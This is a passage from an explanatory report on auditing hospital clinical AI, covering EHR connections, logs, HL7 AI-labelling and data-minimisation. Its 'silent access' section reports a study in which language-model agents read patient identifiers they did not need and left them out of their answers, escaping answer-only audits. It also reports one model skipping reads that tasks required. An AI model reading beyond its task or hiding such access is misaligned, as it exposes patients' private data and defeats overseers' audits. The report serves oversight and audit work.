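# Auditing deployed clinical AI: what it reads, what it triggers and how it changes care

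## What a clinical AI system is connected to, and what an audit of it examines

A clinical AI system is software that uses a learned model to produce outputs that can affect patient care, together with the data feeds, displays and rules around it. Hospitals use these systems to flag patients who are getting worse, sort scans, write notes and, more recently, prepare orders. An audit is a planned check of such a system against stated expectations, using evidence that another person could verify.

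Much of what these systems read and write sits in the electronic health record (EHR), the hospital software that holds patient data and through which staff write notes and place orders. A nurse's temperature reading, a laboratory's potassium result and a doctor's prescription all end up there, normally with a time and an author attached. AI systems can connect to the EHR in several ways. The company that makes the EHR can build in a model, so that a risk score appears as a column in the ward's patient list. A product from another company, or one that the hospital wrote itself, can fetch data through an interface. Many of these interfaces follow FHIR, a common standard for exchanging health data in which each item, such as a lab result or an order, is a separate "resource". The product logs in under a service account, which belongs to software rather than to a named person. Some tools mostly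 bypass the EHR. An imaging product, for example, may take scans directly from the radiology department's archive. An auditor needs to know which arrangement applies because it determines where the records of the system's behaviour are kept and who can provide them.

### Four kinds of system

Risk alerts use the data in a patient's record to calculate how likely the patient is to suffer an event such as cardiac arrest or sepsis (a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs), and warn staff when the figure passes a threshold. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, note that sepsis alerts prompt earlier antibiotics and fluids, and that hospitals use deterioration scores to call rapid-response teams and increase monitoring. False alarms can lead to needless tests and antibiotics, avoidable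 transfers to intensive care, and staff who stop paying attention to alerts.

Imaging triage tools analyse scans and change the order in which radiologists read them. They can also affect patients whose scans they never flagged, because moving one scan up the queue makes others wait longer.

Drafting tools produce text for a clinician to edit and sign. The most common kind, ambient documentation, turns a recording of a consultation into a note. Others write discharge summaries or replies to patients' messages. Their effect on care is harder to see than an alert's, and depends on what the next reader finds or fails to find in the note.

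Agents are systems built on a language model that choose which tools to call, such as a record search or an order form. For the other three kinds of system, a designer decides in advance which data the software reads and what it can trigger. An agent can read different data and trigger different actions from one patient to the next, which makes it the hardest of the four to audit.

### How many hospitals use them

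The best figures for the United States come from a 2025 survey by the American Hospital Association. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, analysed responses from 2,203 hospitals, weighted to represent the country. Overall, 81% used AI of some kind and 66% used AI integrated with the EHR. Seventy per cent used AI to predict health risks in inpatients, a category that includes sepsis alerts, and 55% used it to help interpret images, a broader category than image triage. Hospitals also used AI for ambient documentation (73%) and to write discharge summaries (34%). The survey's list of uses did not include agents.

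Generative AI, which writes text, spread quickly. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports that 31.5% of hospitals used it in 2024. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%. The 77% that Richwine and colleagues give in their summary also counts tools outside the EHR. Both surveys rely on hospitals' own reports. The 2025 analysis counted hospitals that answered "don't know" as non-users, and it counted a hospital with a tool on one ward the same as a hospital with that tool on every ward.

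Many hospitals get AI from several sources. Among those with predictive AI, 74% had models from their EHR's developer, 68% had models from another company and 55% had built or adapted their own. For image interpretation, 73% of users relied solely on sources other than the EHR developer.

Epic, the largest EHR company in the US hospital market, publishes higher numbers. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic expands AI ambitions with agent platform, Cosmos-powered predictions and workflow automation* (2026), the company said in March 2026 that more than 85% of its customers use its AI, and in August that more than 300 health systems use its AI summaries of patients' charts. Its platform for building agents has early adopters, and Epic plans to make it widely available in 2027. Epic sells these products, and its counts may give a customer that has switched on one feature the same weight as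 one that uses fifty. TechTarget's *Two-thirds of Epic hospitals have adopted ambient AI tools* reports a journal study's finding that 62.6% of US hospitals on Epic had adopted ambient documentation by June 2025.

### From data to care in five links

Each of these systems affects the patient through a chain of influence with five links: the data the system reads, the output it computes, the delivery of that output to a person or other software, the action that follows, and the care the patient then receives.

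An imaginary hospital has 400 beds and three clinical AI systems. A sepsis alert recalculates a score from 0 to 100 for each adult inpatient every 15 minutes, and warns the patient's nurse if the score is 60 or above. An imaging triage tool checks head CT scans for bleeding and moves suspicious ones to the top of the radiologists' worklist. An agent searches patients' charts at a doctor's request, drafts notes, and prepares pended orders, which take effect only when a clinician signs them.

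| Link | Sepsis alert | Imaging triage tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read | Vital signs, laboratory results, current medicines | The head CT scan and the details of its request | Whatever parts of the chart it searches |
| Output | A score from 0 to 100 | A flag for suspected bleeding | A draft note or a pended order |
| Delivery | A message to the nurse's phone and a banner in the chart | A new position in the worklist | A draft waiting in the doctor's EHR screen |
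| Action | The nurse examines the patient, calls a doctor or dismisses the alert | A radiologist reads this scan sooner and others later | The doctor signs, edits or deletes |
| Care | Blood cultures, fluids, antibiotics | Earlier treatment of a bleed | Whatever treatment the signed order starts |

Suppose a 71-year-old woman is on a surgical ward two days after a bowel operation. At 02:10 her nurse enters a temperature of 38.6 °C and a pulse of 118, and at 02:25 the laboratory files a raised blood lactate, which can point to failing circulation. The model runs at 02:30 and gives her a score of 64. The nurse opens the alert on her phone at 02:41, examines the patient and telephones the doctor on call, who orders blood cultures and an antibiotic at 03:20. The patient receives the first intravenous dose at 03:55, 85 minutes after the alert fired.

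Any step that night could have gone wrong. The nurse might have taken the temperature at 01:15 but entered it an hour later, leaving the model to use an older, normal value in the meantime. The score might have been only 58. The message might have gone to the phone of a nurse whose shift had ended, or the doctor might have dismissed the alert as ordinary fever after surgery. The antibiotic might have been delayed at the pharmacy. Only the low score is clearly a fault in the model; the others lie in the hospital's data entry, telephones, doctors' judgement and drug supply. The nurse may also have already decided to call the doctor at 02:10, in which case the alert made no difference even though every step worked.

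### Why an accurate model may change nothing, or do harm

In several randomised trials, AI systems made good predictions but had little effect. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 54 trials. In a Danish trial covering 5,242 emergency calls, a model recognised 85% of cardiac arrests. Dispatchers who received its alerts recognised 93.7% of arrests and dispatchers without them 90.5%, a difference that chance could explain. Ceccarelli and colleagues attribute the lack of a clear effect to dispatchers disregarding the alerts, though dispatchers without alerts already recognised nine in ten arrests, which left little room for improvement. An American trial covering 288,832 clinical interactions is a clearer case. The system found 4.6 times as many diagnoses missing from patients' records and clinicians accepted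 22.1% of its alerts, but later measures of care quality did not significantly improve.

Other trials in the same review had better results, which the reviewers attribute to how the hospitals had integrated the system into clinical work. In one trial, a model's predictions triggered prompts for cancer clinicians to talk with seriously ill patients about their wishes, and documented conversations rose from 3.4% to 13.5%. The reviewers' tally for their 15 decision-support trials counts 16 results, so the individual trials are a more reliable guide than the overall tally.

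An accurate model can also do harm, and its accuracy can hide the harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a hypothetical cancer centre that gives palliative radiotherapy to its end-stage patients and wants to treat fewer of them. Researchers build a model that predicts six-month survival from the speed of tumour growth. The centre then reserves radiotherapy for patients with slow-growing tumours, because the model predicts that they will live longer. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the patients who would have benefited lose the treatment, and the predicted gap in survival widens.

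In an invented example, the two groups are equal in size. Of patients with slow tumours, 70% live six months with or without radiotherapy; of patients with fast tumours, 40% do so with it and 20% without. The usual measure of a model's accuracy is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Here it is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen survivor a better forecast than a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting half; 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The AUROC rises from 0.65 before the new policy to 0.75 after it, even though 20 more of every 100 patients with fast tumours die within six months.

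Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out when this can happen. In their set-up, each patient has one yes-or-no feature *x*. The hospital used to treat everyone or no one, and now treats a patient when the model's prediction *f(x)* exceeds a threshold *λ*. They call the pair (*f*, *λ*) self-fulfilling if the AUROC after deployment is at least as high as before, and call the model harmful if outcomes in some group get worse. Neither property depends on how well the model performed on historical data. The reverse case, in which the AUROC falls after deployment, matters more for a sepsis alert. The fall may be a sign of success, because if a hospital starts to treat high-risk patients whom it previously left untreated, and the treatment works, fewer of them have the bad outcome that the model predicted.

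A similar result holds for calibration, the match between predicted and observed risk. In a well-calibrated model, about 20% of patients with a predicted risk of 20% have the event. If a model is well calibrated on the old data and stays so once doctors act on it, outcomes for each kind of patient have not changed, and the model has been useless for decisions. These results come from theory and simulation, with treatment rules much cruder than those of a real ward, and they don't show how often the problem occurs in hospitals. They do show that steady accuracy doesn't prove patients are better off.

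Most published research nevertheless examines only the system's output. *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains* (Waldock, Guni and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies from 17 specialties. Twelve of them (24%) involved live use, and 32 (64%) reported technical performance alone. Four reported override rates, the share of alerts that clinicians decided not to follow, which ranged from 12% to 38%. A later passage contradicts this, counting one study with override rates and four with any results on implementation. The search ended in December 2024, and the review included only studies that reported predictive performance. It would therefore have excluded trials that measured only the effect on care, and any study of drafting tools or agents. Research on what happens after the output is probably somewhat less scarce than the percentages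 suggest, but by either count very few of these studies recorded what clinicians did with an alert.

### Validation, monitoring and audit

Validation before use tests whether a model's outputs match the truth. At the imaginary hospital, analysts might run the sepsis score over last year's admissions and compare it with the diagnoses doctors made when they reviewed the charts. They might also run it in silent mode, which scores live patients but hides the scores from staff. Both methods test the data and the output, but not delivery, action or care.

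A hospital cannot safely rely on accuracy results from elsewhere, so it has to check how a model performs on its own patients. Epic reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. Patel and colleagues pooled three outside studies, with 922,754 patients in all, and found an AUROC of 0.65. Across the nine hospitals in one of those studies, it ranged from 0.54 to 0.72. A vendor's figure is not always inflated, though. The AUROC for Epic's deterioration index was 0.79, close to the company's 0.80.

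Monitoring is the routine measurement of a system between audits, and a framework from Stanford describes how a hospital can organise it. The imaginary hospital might count its sepsis alerts each week and calculate the share that nurses open within 15 minutes. Such figures are easy to collect and will show that something has changed, but they seldom show why.

An audit follows individual cases along the whole chain, from the data the model received to the patient's treatment. The auditors might draw 100 sepsis alerts from the past year, add 100 sepsis patients for whom no alert fired, and establish for each case what data the model had, what score it gave, who received it, what that person did and when treatment began. If the weekly count of alerts halves in March, the auditors may find that the laboratory renamed its lactate test and that the data feed has delivered no lactate results since,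 because it still uses the old name. In that case, the model has not changed, and the validation was sound when the analysts did it.

Audits can be scheduled or prompted by an incident, and the medical algorithmic audit, a published procedure for investigating a system's errors, suits both. For either kind, the hospital has to write down beforehand what it expects at each link, for instance that vital signs are at most an hour old when the model uses them, or that nurses open 90% of alerts within 15 minutes. Without this list, the auditors can report that the woman on the surgical ward waited 85 minutes for her antibiotic, but they have no agreed basis for calling that too long.

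## Listing a system's connections and collecting its records

Before auditors can compare a system's behaviour with what the hospital expects of it, they have to find out where its data come from, where its outputs go and which of those steps leave a record. They start with a connection list, which names every data feed the system reads, every service account it uses, every rule that acts on its outputs, every display that shows them, and every person or program that receives them.

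### Building the connection list

No single document contains all of this. A configuration export, a file of the system's current settings, gives the alert threshold, the wards where the system runs and the codes it uses for laboratory tests. Interface documents describe which data two products were designed to exchange and how often, but they may be years out of date. The vendor should also supply facts about the model, such as its intended use and how the vendor validated it. US certification rules have required EHR software to offer 31 such facts about each predictive tool, but Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) reports that this requirement ends on 28 December 2026, so hospitals will have to ask for them by contract.

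The hospital's IT department can list the service accounts in the EHR. *FHIR Authentication and Authorization Patterns for Production Workloads*, a paper from the FHIR software vendor Fire Arrow, recommends that each service account have a documented owner, scope and schedule for changing its credentials. An account with no owner may belong to a pilot project that nobody remembered to switch off. Auditors should check at the start whether any products share an account, because they won't be able to tell those products apart in the EHR's logs.

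Interviews reveal undocumented connections, such as a ward manager copying the morning's risk scores into a spreadsheet for the bed meeting. It helps to ask people what they did with their last alert, because when asked what normally happens, they tend to describe the official procedure.

The auditors then follow a fictitious test patient's record through the system. At the imaginary hospital, they enter a high temperature, a fast pulse and a raised lactate, and record when each later step occurs. The model gives a score of 71, a message reaches the assigned nurse's phone and a banner appears in the chart. The score also appears in the bed managers' office, on a screen nobody had listed. That screen reads from a copy of the EHR database, so it does not appear in the alert's configuration.

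| Kind of connection | Entry for the sepsis alert | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Data feed | Vital signs, laboratory results and current medicines | Interface document; the test patient's values in the model's input |
| Service account | One login that can read charts and write scores | The EHR's list of accounts |
| Rule | Warn at a score of 60 or above, adult inpatients only | Configuration export |
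| Display | Phone message, chart banner, bed managers' screen | Test patient |
| Recipient | The nurse whom the staffing list assigns to the patient; the bed managers | Interviews; test patient |

One test patient covers only one route through the system, so the auditors need others, such as a patient who scores 59, one with no lactate result, one whose nurse has just gone off shift and one who moves between wards. Most of these runs are safer in a test copy of the EHR, but its settings often differ from the live system's and it may not be connected to any phones. The auditors should therefore do at least one run on the live system, after warning staff, and they must remove the test record from any later counts.

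### What each record contains and leaves out

Auditors usually start with the EHR access log. Each entry lists a login, a patient, a time and the part of the chart the user opened. Hospitals keep this log largely to catch staff who look at records without a reason, so it tracks people's activity more completely than software's. A data feed that copies a thousand results may appear as a single entry, and a model that runs inside the EHR's own database may not appear at all.

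Software that exchanges data through FHIR can log each request as an AuditEvent, a FHIR resource that records who requested what and when. HL7, the organisation that maintains FHIR, includes a field for search terms in its definition, so an entry can show that an agent searched for every potassium result since January. HL7 explains that servers would not normally allow AuditEvents to be changed or deleted, because either would compromise the record. Access is typically limited to security, privacy and system administration, so auditors should arrange theirs early.

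AuditEvents often leave out detail by design. IHE's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP)*, instructions from a body that helps vendors apply health-data standards consistently, recommends storing identifiers instead of details wherever possible, which keeps the log small and exposes less private information. An entry may therefore hold a laboratory result's identifier but not its value. Some FHIR servers don't produce these records by default. HAPI FHIR's *Basic Audit Log Patterns (BALP) Interceptor*, part of the manual for an open-source FHIR server, describes a component that generates them automatically once the operator registers it. Vendors can also define their own version of the format, as athenahealth's *Implementation Guide* does for the company's EHR.

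A model inference log records the time, patient, model version, input values and output for each run of the model. The inputs are the most valuable part. If a nurse corrects a mistyped temperature an hour after the run, the chart will show the corrected value, and only the inference log will still have the one the model used. Vendors hold many of these logs. Some logs include only the scores that crossed the threshold, so auditors cannot use them to study the patients the model missed.

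An agent's tool-call log lists, in order, each search or form the agent used, with the terms it entered and the results it got back. To save space, the software may store only the number of results. Even a complete log does not show which results affected the final draft.

Alert and paging logs record when an alert fired, which device received the message, and when someone opened or dismissed it. They do not record any bedside visit that followed or conversations between nurses about the alert. An "opened" entry can also mean that someone cleared the message just to stop the phone buzzing.

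Order histories record who created, changed, signed or cancelled each order, and when. They do not show treatments that a doctor considered and rejected. When a doctor gives an order by telephone, the recorded time may be when a nurse typed it in.

For drafting tools, auditors compare the draft with the text the clinician signed. This works only if the software keeps the draft, and some products overwrite it on signing unless the hospital changes a setting. Auditors can infer from an edit that somebody read the passage, but they can't tell from an unchanged draft how much of it the clinician checked.

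### HL7's guide to marking AI content

These logs stay where the software wrote them, so a doctor who receives a patient's summary from another hospital cannot check that hospital's tool-call log to find out whether AI wrote the summary. HL7's draft guide *AI Transparency on FHIR* is meant to show the use of AI in the health data themselves, through a label and a provenance record.

Any FHIR resource that AI produced or altered, even in part, must carry the label AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"), a code in a metadata field called *meta.security*. Every type of resource has this field in the same place, so software can check it without a further search. A system can also mark individual elements, for example to show that AI wrote only the conclusion of a diagnostic report. The label does not show which AI was involved, how much it contributed or whether a clinician reviewed the result.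 Its designers once hoped to include more detail. *AI use Transparency in Healthcare* (2025), a blog post by a member of the project, set out to distinguish data that AI had authored, data that AI had recommended and a human had approved, and data that AI had only helped a human to write. The current label does not separate these cases.

A provenance record, a separate resource that points to the data it describes, can supply the missing details. Suppose the imaginary hospital's agent prepares an order for potassium and a doctor signs it. The record would link to the order and include the time, the agent's name and version, the doctor as reviewer, the prompt, and the data the agent received, such as a potassium result of 3.1 and the list of current medicines. It can also link to a model card, a standard description of a model and the data behind it.

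This record is optional. The HL7 guide tells recipients not to treat a missing provenance record as evidence that AI was absent, because it means only that nobody recorded the details. Missing records make it harder for a hospital to trace the effects of a fault. If version 2.3 of the agent turns out to confuse two drugs, staff can search for provenance records that name that version and review the notes and orders it helped to produce. They can do the same for a faulty prompt or source document. With labels alone, they could find everything AI had touched but could not tell which items involved version 2.3. HL7 notes that organisations that need this kind of search would have to require provenance records in their own policy, and any hospital with several AI systems probably needs it.

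A missing label is not conclusive either. The guide does not cover detecting AI, and HL7 describes the label as a declaration by the system that produced the data. The guide also does not yet cover older formats such as HL7 v2, which many hospital interfaces still use. An earlier HL7 draft recommended labels but let vendors use provenance records alone. HL7 made labels compulsory only after members voted and commented on the draft in a ballot, so a product that follows the earlier text may leave AI content unlabelled.

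More fundamentally, the label applies to data, and an AI system can change a decision without writing any data. The 71-year-old woman's doctor ordered an antibiotic after the sepsis alert, but the order would carry no label because a person wrote it. In one of HL7's examples, an AI system analyses laboratory results before an appointment and the doctor discusses the analysis with the patient, but the record contains only the final report.

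HL7's pages also differ on which inputs a provenance record should list. The requirements include the resources provided to the AI, while the appointment example includes only the information that the AI judged relevant and used, and leaves the record of its wider search to the audit trail. If an agent reads a whole medical history and relies on two results, its provenance record could therefore list the whole history or just those two results. Auditors should ask the vendor which kind of list it produces, and should check AuditEvents for everything the agent read before they consider whether it needed all that data. HL7's guide does not define an AuditEvent for AI, but HL7 Austria's *Resource Profile* (2026), an early draft dated June, defines one.

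HL7 does not appear to have formally published the guide. The page for HL7's ballot version states that no official version exists yet. By late November 2026 the working copy was headed "STU 1", meaning a first standard for trial use, but it also carried a notice from HL7 that it was not an authorised publication. Working copies routinely carry that notice, so it does not show whether HL7 has published the guide.

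The guide has very little known adoption. Health Samurai's *AI Transparency on FHIR walkthrough* (2026), a software company's account of a meeting in August, describes live use in two German practices with about ten doctors. The developer reported that planning with an AI coding agent took about an hour and implementation took a day. At the time, his product wrote provenance records without the AIAST label, and he opened a request during the meeting to add it. The product also ran several models in a chain, from speech recognition to data extraction. The guide does not cover such chains, and his team stored the transcript separately with its own provenance record. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI, 2026) announced in January that the guide uses its model card, but this shows support for a document format, not adoption by hospitals. With so little known adoption, auditors will mostly have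 to work from the logs for now.

### Joining the records

To reconstruct a case, the auditors match entries from different logs by patient, time, model version and output identifier. The output identifier is a unique number that the software gives to each score or draft and, ideally, passes on with it. For the woman on the surgical ward, the joined record looks like this.

| Time | Source | Entry | Matched by |
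|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10 | EHR | Temperature 38.6 °C, pulse 118 | Patient and time |
| 02:25 | EHR | Raised lactate | Patient and time |
| 02:30 | Inference log | Score 64, model version 3.2, output 88121 | Patient and time |
| 02:30 | Alert log | Alert fired | Output 88121 |
| 02:41 | Paging log | Nurse opened the message | Output 88121 |
| 03:20 | Order history | Blood cultures and antibiotic | Patient and time |
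| 03:55 | Medication record | First dose | Order number |

The order at 03:20 is the hardest record to link to the alert because it does not carry the output identifier. Only the patient and the time connect the two, and the doctor might have placed the order for another reason. The auditors have to choose a time window in advance, say three hours, and accept that it will include some unrelated orders and miss some late ones. Inaccurate clocks also make records harder to match. If the paging server runs four minutes fast, the nurse opened the message at 02:37, not at the logged time of 02:41. The auditors can use the test patient to find such errors, because they noted the true time of each step and can compare it with every log.

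The model version matters if the audit period includes an update. If the hospital moved from version 3.1 to 3.2 in June, a full-year average mixes results from both versions and doesn't accurately describe either one.

The auditors should also report how many entries failed to match and examine those entries. If 12 of 400 alerts have no match in the paging log and nine of the 12 come from a single ward, that ward's phones may not be receiving messages. Dropping the unmatched alerts would remove the worst delivery failures from the audit and make the system look better than it is.

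### When the agent uses the doctor's login

A more serious failure occurs when two actors share one identity. At 09:10 a doctor at the imaginary hospital opens a patient's chart and asks the agent, which works under her login, to draft a progress note. Over the next ten minutes, the EHR access log records 64 reads in her name, 60 of them within 26 seconds. The agent's tool-call log records three searches in those 26 seconds, with 57 results in total, but not which items were returned. The other three of the 60 reads were therefore the doctor's own, made when she opened the chart, but the auditors cannot tell which three. The patient wants to know whether the AI read a psychiatrist's letter that is among the 60, and the auditors cannot answer.

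The orders raise the same problem. The tool-call log shows that the agent filled in one order form at 09:17. The order history shows two new orders in that minute, with the doctor listed as the author of both. An auditor who searched only for orders from the agent's service account would find none, and might report that the agent had never prepared an order.

Fire Arrow's *Agentic LLM Access to FHIR Data* recommends this design, in which the agent passes the user's own access token, which proves who is logged in, to the FHIR server. The reason is sound, because the agent then can't see anything that the user couldn't. But the design makes auditing harder. Birkholz (2026) describes the same problem in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft proposal for internet systems in general: existing audit mechanisms often capture isolated events without consistently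 showing who delegated what to an agent.

A hospital can keep the doctor's access limits on the agent and still distinguish the agent's reads from the doctor's. Fire Arrow's *MCP for FHIR* describes a design in which the agent presents one credential for itself and another for the person it serves. The server applies that person's access limits, and the system records both identities. IHE has a pattern that combines a FHIR request and details of the access token in one AuditEvent, but this helps only if the token identifies the agent. The hospital should also have the agent send a task identifier with every request and have the EHR store it. These changes won't fix old logs, but auditors can sort the reads in them into the agent's, the doctor's and undetermined. They should tell the patient that they can't determine whether the agent or the doctor read the psychiatrist's letter.

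### What operational logs cannot establish

Even perfectly linked records contain only what the logs were built to capture. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) argues that data from monitoring or regulatory reporting can be accurate and still fail to support a comparison between systems. Its case study is self-driving cars. California collected reports of disengagements, the moments when a test car's automated driving stopped, but companies tested different cars on different roads, so a low rate could reflect an easy route. Federal crash reports had no matching figure for miles driven. A study of 7.14 million driverless miles by Waymo's cars included mileage and compared their crashes with those of human drivers. This makes it stronger evidence, but the comparison still depends on whether the human drivers faced similar conditions.

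The problems that Lin and colleagues identify are easy to find in a hospital. First, the measure may not match the claim. A hospital may know that nurses open 95% of sepsis alerts within 15 minutes without knowing whether anyone examined the patients. Counts also need a denominator. If one ward misses twelve cases of sepsis and another misses four, the first may simply have treated three times as many septic patients. Finally, results from surgical wards may not apply to the cancer unit, where fever and abnormal blood counts are common for other reasons.

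An alert log records only patients for whom an alert fired, so searching it can't find the cases the system missed. The vendor may also hold the inference logs and decide what counts as an error. Lin and colleagues ask such companies to be open about their definitions and methods, and call for independent checks where possible. They don't want to exclude these companies, since often nobody else has the data.

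Their remedy is an "evaluation contract", a written statement of what a claim assumes, agreed before anyone interprets the data. The imaginary hospital might want to claim that its sepsis alert leads to faster treatment on the surgical wards. Its contract would define treatment as the first antibiotic dose, include every surgical patient with sepsis whether or not an alert fired, and name a comparison group. It would also list the events missing from the logs and require someone outside the team that runs the alert to do the analysis. The logs could supply the dose times, but doctors would have to review charts to identify the patients with sepsis, and the logs could not show what would have happened without the alert.

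The paper is a position statement with no new measurements, and Lin and colleagues say more study is needed on how far the contract applies to other fields. Still, their advice to plan the evidence before a system goes live is easy to justify. If the paging server deletes its logs after 90 days, auditors who arrive in October cannot find out who received the alerts in March.

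## What data the system reads

The logs show what a system read. To judge whether it read the right things, auditors compare three sets of data. The granted set is every type of data that the system's permissions allow it to read, the used set is what it read during the audit period, and the needed set is what its task requires. The mismatches between them have names of their own:

- Excess permission is data that the system may read but does not need.
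- Unneeded reading is data that it read without needing it.
- Missing input is data that it needed and did not read.

At the imaginary hospital, the agent drafts daily progress notes for surgical patients. Its settings let it read 14 types of data. The tool-call log shows that it read nine, and the surgeons say a progress note needs seven.

| Data types | Number | Granted | Used | Needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
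| Vital signs, laboratory results, current medicines, doctors' notes, nursing notes, operation report | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Fluid balance | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Psychiatric letters, contact details, insurance details | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Genetic tests, sexual health records, appointment history, billing codes | 4 | Yes | No | No |

The agent has permission to read 14 types of data but needs only 7, so it has 7 excess permissions. It read 9 types, of which it needed 6, so it read 3 types unnecessarily and missed 1 that it needed, fluid balance. Subtracting 7 from 14 gives the number of excess permissions only because the agent is permitted to read all 7 types it needs. If it had permission to read another unneeded type instead of fluid balance, it would have 8 excess permissions, and the hospital would have to grant access before the agent could read the missing data. Because the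 agent already has that access and doesn't use it, its instructions need to change. For the patient, the missing input is the most urgent of these findings, because a doctor who relies on the draft may not notice her three litres of retained fluid.

Clinicians should list the data a task needs before they see the log, because otherwise whatever the agent read starts to look necessary. The list should also set a time range, since ten years of laboratory results and three days of them both count as one type of data. Auditors can check a sepsis model's list once per version, but for an agent they need to check a sample of tasks. The rate of unneeded reading is the share of sampled tasks with at least one unneeded read, so 46 out of 200 drafting tasks would be 23%.

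### Access scopes and the minimum necessary standard

Software that uses FHIR normally receives its permissions as access scopes. These are short codes attached to its access token that name a type of resource and what the software may do with it. Scopes often allow more access than the task requires. FHIR stores temperatures, laboratory results and smoking history as the same type of resource, an Observation, so a plain scope for Observations gives access to all three. A scope for documents can cover both the operation report and the psychiatrist's letter. Newer scopes can be limited to one category, such as laboratory results, but only if the hospital's server supports this. An agent that uses a doctor's access token may have permissions as broad as the doctor's.

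In the United States, the health privacy law HIPAA also restricts what a hospital may let its systems read. The Department of Health and Human Services explains in *Minimum Necessary Requirement* that hospitals must take reasonable steps to limit the identifiable health data they use, disclose or request to the minimum that the purpose requires. The regulation, which Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations* reproduces, also binds business associates, the companies that handle patient data on a hospital's behalf. Many AI vendors are business associates.

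The minimum necessary standard doesn't apply when healthcare providers request data or disclose it to each other for treatment. It does apply when a hospital uses the data internally for treatment, according to HHS's *Won't the HIPAA Privacy Rule's minimum necessary restrictions impede the delivery of quality health care*. But the hospital has wide discretion and can give doctors and nurses access to entire records according to their role, without reviewing each use. If a role needs the whole record, the hospital must state and justify this in its policy.

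An agent that reads a full chart for a treating doctor may therefore comply with the law. HHS wrote this guidance in 2002 and 2003, and it describes access in terms of people and their jobs. Auditors should therefore check whether the hospital's policy covers software that chooses what to read. A hospital can also set a stricter rule that agents may read only what the current task requires.

### Silent access

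An agent can look up a patient's telephone number and leave it out of its answer. Anyone who checks only the answer will miss this access. *Accessed, never disclosed* (Lee, Banerjee and Lee, 2026) measured how often this happens in 374,000 trials with five language models.

In one study, researchers generated records for 100 synthetic patients and replaced names, telephone numbers and other identifiers with unique marker strings. Each model had three tools: one for identifiers, one for clinical information and one for laboratory results. Of the nine tasks, five required no identifiers (for example, checking for drug interactions) and four required them (for example, looking up a record number). In each trial, the model first chose which tools to call, then wrote an answer using only what those tools had returned. A trial counted as silent access if the model called the identifier tool for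 a task that didn't need it but no marker string appeared in the answer.

Suppose a model runs *N* trials of tasks that need no identifiers. In *a* of them it reads identifiers but leaves them out of its answer, and in *b* it reads them and repeats at least one in its answer. The rate of unneeded reading is (*a* + *b*)/*N*, and the rate of silent access is *a*/*N*. An audit of answers alone would miss a fraction *a*/(*a* + *b*) of the unneeded reads.

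The models worked under four sets of standing instructions. One told them to gather everything they could, one contained no privacy policy, one added a sentence that restricted identifiers to cases where they were strictly necessary, and one contained a full policy based on HIPAA. The researchers also varied the user's request, using a plain version and several that pressed the model to read more than it needed. The table leaves out the instruction to gather everything and combines the other three conditions. For GPT-5.5, it shows averages of the study's separate results.

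| Model | Trials with an unneeded read | Trials with silent access |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24.4% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 18.8% | 9.8% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 10.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% |

Stricter instructions reduced unneeded reading. When told to gather everything, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS read identifiers unnecessarily in 13.8% to 96.9% of trials. Under the full policy, they did so in 1.3% to 6.7%, with silent access in 1.1% to 6.2%. GPT-5.5 made unneeded reads in 20.9% of trials when told to gather everything, in 0.51% with no policy, and in none under either policy. Claude Opus 4.8 made no unneeded reads under any instructions, but under the one-sentence policy it also skipped 15.4% of the reads that tasks required, which an audit that counted only unneeded reads would have missed.

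Most of the unneeded reading came from trials where the user pressed for it. With a plain request, and without the instruction to gather everything, DeepSeek, Qwen and GPT-OSS made unneeded reads in 0.3% to 1.3% of trials. Under the most effective kind of pressure, they did so in 43% to 76%. Under the full policy, the only silent access left was in trials where the user pushed against the policy. A hospital whose staff ask ordinary questions should therefore expect rates well below those in the table. The extra reading did not clearly improve the answers, although the two AI raters that scored them agreed only moderately.

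Lee and colleagues then tested a check before each read, using 5,188 identifier-tool calls that DeepSeek had proposed under the full policy. Without a check, silent access occurred in 3.72% of trials that needed no identifiers. The rate fell to about 0.02% when DeepSeek reviewed its own proposals and to zero when Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed them. DeepSeek wrongly blocked 1.25% of necessary reads, and Claude blocked 0.57%. A fixed rule based on the type of task made no errors, but it used the researchers' own labels, which left almost no chance of error. The AI reviewers were also given the criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks, so these results are a best case. On a ward, somebody has to work out what each task needs, which is difficult for a request such as "get me up to speed on this patient".

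The experiment's tools also kept identifiers apart from clinical data, whereas a real note may contain a telephone number in the middle of a paragraph about chest pain. The experiment did not test whether the models read clinical data they did not need, such as the psychiatrist's letter. The researchers decided which tasks required identifiers without asking clinicians to review their choices. The models ran with different settings, and GPT-5.5 and Claude each ran with only one wording of the requests, so the study is weak evidence for ranking the models.

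Auditors can repeat the method on a small scale. In a test copy of the EHR, they give a fictitious patient a unique telephone number and ask the agent for 50 progress notes. If the agent reads the contact details in 12 runs, according to the tool-call log, and includes the number in three of those drafts, the rate of unneeded reading is 24%. The rate of silent access is 18%, because in nine runs the agent read the number but left it out of the draft. Auditors who searched only the drafts would find three of the 12 reads.

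### Late, missing, changed and misfiled data

A system with the right permissions can request the right data and still receive data that describes the patient poorly. Most models will calculate a score from whatever they receive.

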